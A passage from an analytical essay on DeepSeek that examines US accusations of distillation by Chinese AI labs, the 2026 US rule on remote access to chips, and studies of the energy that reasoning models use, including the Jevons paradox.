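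Later events justified Chen's choice of Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. In November 2026 it released GLM-5.4 and was working on a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than four times the size of V3. Like Moonshot, it was still competing with American developers nearly two years after Chen's guide. Chen was right that DeepSeek had capable domestic rivals but underestimated how many would keep building their own large models.

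### The distillation accusations

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, offered another explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency. He told Fox News on 28 January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune noted that he gave no details. Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*. If the accusation is true, some of the efficiency that Chen credited to the controls came from models that OpenAI had already paid to develop.

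DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's pretraining data, which came from the web, would have included some text generated by other companies' models.

The US government made its most detailed accusation a year later. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. The agencies also alleged that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.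 They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, and the agencies may have meant those. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the originals, but o1, the reasoning model that R1 rivalled, isn't on the list. The agencies published no logs or account records, so outsiders can't check the claim about the original R1.

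The case against the industry as a whole is stronger, partly because Chinese researchers have described the practice themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

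A few thousand good examples can change how a model reasons, but they don't replace pretraining. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation could therefore have improved V3 and R1 considerably without explaining why V3's pretraining was cheap.

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. Chan reported that Mao Ning, a spokesperson, urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to the state-run Global Times in *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

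Chinese officials had taken a different position in private. At talks in Chengdu that July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters. A US official also said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design, though they too assumed that a gap remained.

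### The controls in 2026

DeepSeek has since moved part of its work to Chinese hardware. It adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported in July that it was designing its own chip. According to TMTPost's account of that report, the project is at an early stage and the chip is for inference (answering users' requests), not training. Ascend chips also have to handle training, so some of their hardware is wasted when they only run inference.

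Graylin and Triolo could fairly point to this as the self-sufficiency they had predicted. Self-sufficiency is also expensive. People in the industry estimate that designing an advanced AI chip costs about $500 million, with no guarantee that it will work well or reach mass production. DeepSeek, which had refused outside investment for years, raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, partly to pay for chips and data centres.

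Other companies kept using Nvidia's chips by renting them abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that chips in foreign data centres were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. On 19 November 2026 the US moved to close this route with a new rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said would prevent companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions.

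Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on arithmetic speed. KIberblick converts this to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

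By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, which would be about 2.7 times the limit. A company with 750 H100s, just under the limit, could still complete V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in about five months instead of eight weeks. So the rule would slow a repeat of V3 without preventing it, and is a much greater obstacle to the larger models that Chinese companies now want to train.

The first reported effects match that estimate. A week after the rule took effect, people familiar with the companies told Reuters that Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it lost all access to computing power abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model, according to the same report. One source blamed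 the delay partly on American companies' improving defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

These forecasts are anonymous, and the rule can hardly have caused a delay that began before it took effect. They are still the most direct evidence so far that Chinese developers expect delays when they lose access to chips. Z.ai's other news that week seems to fit Chen's thesis better. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large.

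## A small test as evidence: how much energy the model uses

O'Donnell wrote about DeepSeek and energy three times in eight days and changed his mind after the first. In his 28 January essay he suggested that the $500 billion Stargate plan, backed by OpenAI and SoftBank, might in theory be less urgent if other companies could learn to do as much as DeepSeek with as few chips. On 31 January he called the hope that DeepSeek would cut AI's energy use misleading. On 4 February he acknowledged that he had himself described the model as efficient.

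The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the essay was mainly about the cost of training a model and the 31 January story was mainly about inference. Between the two pieces, O'Donnell had obtained one small set of measurements.

### Chamberlin's test

The measurements came from Scott Chamberlin (2025) of Neuralwatt, a company that works on reducing AI's energy use. He gave the same 40 prompts to Meta's Llama 3.3 and to the largest of R1's distilled models, which DeepSeek had built from Llama 3.3. Both models have 70 billion parameters, and he ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

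One prompt asked whether it is acceptable to lie to protect someone's feelings. DeepSeek's model wrote about 1,000 words and used 17,800 joules, or about 4.9 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for half an hour. That was 41% more than Meta's model used on the same prompt, which puts Meta's answer at about 12,600 joules. Over all 40 prompts, DeepSeek's model used 87% more energy than Meta's.

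Nearly all of the difference in energy use came from the length of the answers. The two models used about the same energy per token, but DeepSeek's wrote 1.87 times as many tokens. It was also 4.8% slower, so it ran for about twice as long.

Equal energy per token is expected, because the two models have the same architecture. The test therefore isolates fairly well the effect of training an existing model to reason at length. It can't measure the efficiency of DeepSeek's own design, because the distilled model lacks the full R1's mixture-of-experts design. The distilled model uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token, while the full R1 uses 37 billion.

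The full R1 could use less energy per token than the distilled model because it does about half the arithmetic. It could also use more, because its parameters take up the memory of several chips. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. An ordinary version with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts version with 30 billion. But a version with 235 billion parameters, only 22 billion of them active at a time, used more than the 32-billion one because it needed eight chips instead of one.

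O'Donnell wrote that Chamberlin had tested only a medium-sized version of R1 on a small number of prompts, that the two models served different purposes, and that nobody had yet done a rigorous study. The test is too small to support a general figure such as 87%. His broader point is better supported, because a model that writes more tokens at the same energy per token must use more energy.

### The 512-joule comparison

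The article also cited a University of Michigan finding that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 512 joules per response. DeepSeek's 17,800 joules is about 35 times as much, but most of that gap comes from differences between the two tests. Chamberlin's own figure for a Meta model of that size was about 12,600 joules, roughly 25 times the Michigan average. Comparing DeepSeek with the Michigan average therefore doesn't show how much energy reasoning adds.

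The Michigan team's method explains much of it. Companies usually run many requests through a chip as a batch, so that each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it can produce a token for every request. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the energy used by chips that are handling as many requests as the server allows, then divides it among the tokens produced. Its prompts come from ordinary chatbot conversations, which tend to have fairly short answers.

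Chamberlin's figures look more like those from a chip serving one request at a time. A 1,000-word answer is about 1,300 tokens, so his model used about 13 or 14 joules per token. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. If Chamberlin compressed the model to one byte per parameter (at two bytes it would not fit on the chip), the H100 could read all 70 billion parameters, as it must for each token, at most 48 times a second. At close to the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, that is about 14 joules per token.

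A server uses more energy per token when it handles requests one at a time. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on an eight-chip server with seven model set-ups, including the same distilled R1 that Chamberlin used. Energy per token was 2.9 to 18.5 times as high as on a fully loaded server, and the distilled R1 used 33 joules per token. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) reports that better software methods for serving requests can also cut energy use, by up to 73%.

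These differences are large enough to account for the whole gap. If the Michigan answers averaged 400 tokens, for example, 512 joules would be about 1.3 joules per token. Chamberlin's Llama would then have used roughly ten times as much energy per token and generated a little over twice as many tokens, or about 25 times as much energy per answer.

The magazine's much larger energy investigation, which O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart published in May 2025, supports the same conclusion. Working with the Michigan researchers, they estimated that a response from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used 6,706 joules, including an allowance for cooling and other equipment, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That is about half of what Chamberlin's test implies for a Llama model less than a fifth of the size. The reporters relied on Meta's open models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic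 would not give them useful figures.

### Savings in training, costs in use

Other journalists argued that DeepSeek would save energy. *Why DeepSeek could be good news for energy consumption* (Laws, 2025), an interview for the University of Illinois, presented the company's approach as a way to save electricity and money. The Verge contrasted V3's roughly 2,000 training chips with the 16,000 or more that competitors used. It also quoted the energy researcher Singh, who compared V3 to a customer service firm that calls on only the experts it needs.

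Singh's comparison describes the mixture-of-experts design well, but The Verge mistakenly applied it to V3's "auxiliary-loss-free strategy", which spreads work evenly among the experts and is not the source of the saving. V3 also compresses the data it stores about earlier text, which reduces memory use during inference. None of these savings appear in Chamberlin's results, because he tested a Llama model.

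DeepSeek did save energy in training. An H800 draws at most 700 watts, so V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours used no more than about 2 gigawatt-hours in the chips. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, or up to 21.6 gigawatt-hours at the same power. On these figures, training V3 used a little under 20 gigawatt-hours less than training Llama 3.1.

If a service handled a billion queries a day and one in ten needed long reasoning, the extra energy would use up DeepSeek's entire training saving in about three weeks. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates that a typical query to a large model takes 0.31 watt-hours in a well-run data centre, and that long reasoning raises this more than tenfold. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* gives the study's totals for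 a service of that size: 0.73 gigawatt-hours a day if no query needs long reasoning, and about 1.7 if one in ten does.

This supports O'Donnell's suggestion that inference could cancel out the savings in training, at least for the most popular services. Cancelling them out would take far longer for a model with few users. The Microsoft researchers think better hardware, software and models could together cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20.

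Reasoning also adds to training energy, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write huge numbers of long answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that post-training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, took 98,464 kilowatt-hours, 17 times as much as post-training the standard version. R1's reasoning training used a similar amount, at most 103,000 kilowatt-hours (147,000 GPU-hours at 700 watts). That is only about a twentieth of what V3's training used.

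### What later measurements found

Researchers have since measured many more reasoning models. The best-known result came in December 2025 from the AI Energy Score project, which ran 40 open models on 1,000 prompts (Metz and Bass, 2025, *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*). *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, included the full R1. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured one model on mathematics problems with reasoning on and off, and Yang and Armour did the same with 44 model set-ups on a wider range of tests.

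| Source | Comparison | Energy with reasoning, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin | Distilled R1 (70 billion) and Llama 3.3 | 1.9 |
| *MÖVE* | Full R1 and Mistral Large 3, of similar size | 1.7 |
| *MÖVE* | Distilled R1 (32 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 3.7 |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Same model on competition mathematics | 1.8 |
| Yang and Armour | Same models on seven kinds of test | 3.7 on average |
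| Chung and colleagues | Hard problems with reasoning and ordinary chat without | 25 on average |
| Metz and Bass | Models with reasoning and models without it | 30 on average |

All of these studies found that reasoning takes more energy, but the multiple depends heavily on what they compared. Chung and colleagues compared different tasks, so their figure of 25 includes the difference between a hard problem and a casual question. Individual models can also be far from the average. In the AI Energy Score tests, a distilled version of R1 used 7,626 watt-hours with reasoning and 50 without, a ratio of about 150. If energy per token stayed the same, an answer of 5,000 tokens with reasoning would have shrunk to about 33 tokens without it. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used only 1.6 times as much energy on its highest reasoning setting as on its lowest.

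The AI Energy Score project also serves requests one at a time, so its absolute figures are far above those of a busy data centre. The ratios, however, may be too low. Chamberlin found equal energy per token, and *Where Does the Energy Go?* found a difference of less than 0.4% between the two modes, but on a fully loaded server long answers use more energy per token. A model keeps data in memory about every token it has read or written, so long answers leave room for fewer requests in the batch. For one Qwen model, Chung and colleagues found that this multiplied energy per token by 2.1, in answers that were also 11 times as long. Chamberlin's method would have missed this effect.

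Yang and Armour also found that turning on reasoning, which used the extra energy, raised a model's average score by a median of 4.5 points, but eight of the 44 set-ups scored lower. Some of those scores fell because the models reached the tests' length limit before finishing an answer.

Results like these support a warning that Sasha Luccioni, an AI and climate researcher at Hugging Face, gave O'Donnell in January 2025. She feared that enthusiasm for DeepSeek would lead companies to add reasoning to everything, including products that didn't need it, and that this would cancel any gains in efficiency. Luccioni later co-led the AI Energy Score project, and in December she again advised people to match the model to the task.

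Developers now partly address this by letting users choose how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% but uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. The extra tokens may be worthwhile for a hard proof, but they are wasted on a question about who won a football match. Open models often default to the maximum setting, so users save energy only if they turn it down.

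### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his reply to the idea that using fuel economically lowers consumption: "the very contrary is the truth". Efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so people found more uses for it.

Economists call this increase in use a rebound. Suppose a new model halves the energy needed for each answer. If people ask for the same number of answers, total energy falls by 50%. If they ask for 50% more, it falls by only 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), so the rebound cancels half of the saving. Total energy rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers. Economists call this backfire, and Jevons claimed that it happened with coal. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) notes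 that some researchers deny the rebound effect, especially in this strongest form.

O'Donnell found a version of the argument in Amodei's essay on export controls. Amodei wrote that companies put everything they save on training into making smarter models, because intelligence is so valuable, and end up spending more. His argument is about companies' training budgets, whereas Jevons's was about customers responding to a lower price. Amodei knows his own industry well, but he offered no energy measurements.

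Chamberlin predicted a Jevons effect in inference, as did a University of Oxford notice about DeepSeek that February. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) went further, arguing that even a thousandfold improvement in software would probably go into deeper reasoning and wider use. These predictions are more confident than the evidence warrants. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) says it "empirically validates" the paradox, but it uses a simulation in which halving the price of AI more than doubles its use. That result follows from the simulation's assumptions about demand, and real customers might behave differently.

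Total demand is rising. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

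This growth is compatible with the Jevons paradox but doesn't prove it, because demand might have grown as much or more without any gains in efficiency. Data centres' recent history doesn't settle the question. Their workload rose by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use rose by only 20% to 70%, from 200 terawatt-hours to between 240 and 340, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). If the energy used per unit of work had stayed at its 2015 level, the same workload would have taken 880 terawatt-hours.

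Efficiency saved at least 540 terawatt-hours a year if people would have wanted all of that computing anyway. But if they wanted most of it only because it had become cheap, efficiency may have saved nothing or even increased total energy use. Testing the claim for AI would require estimating how much people would use it today if each answer still took as much energy as in January 2025.
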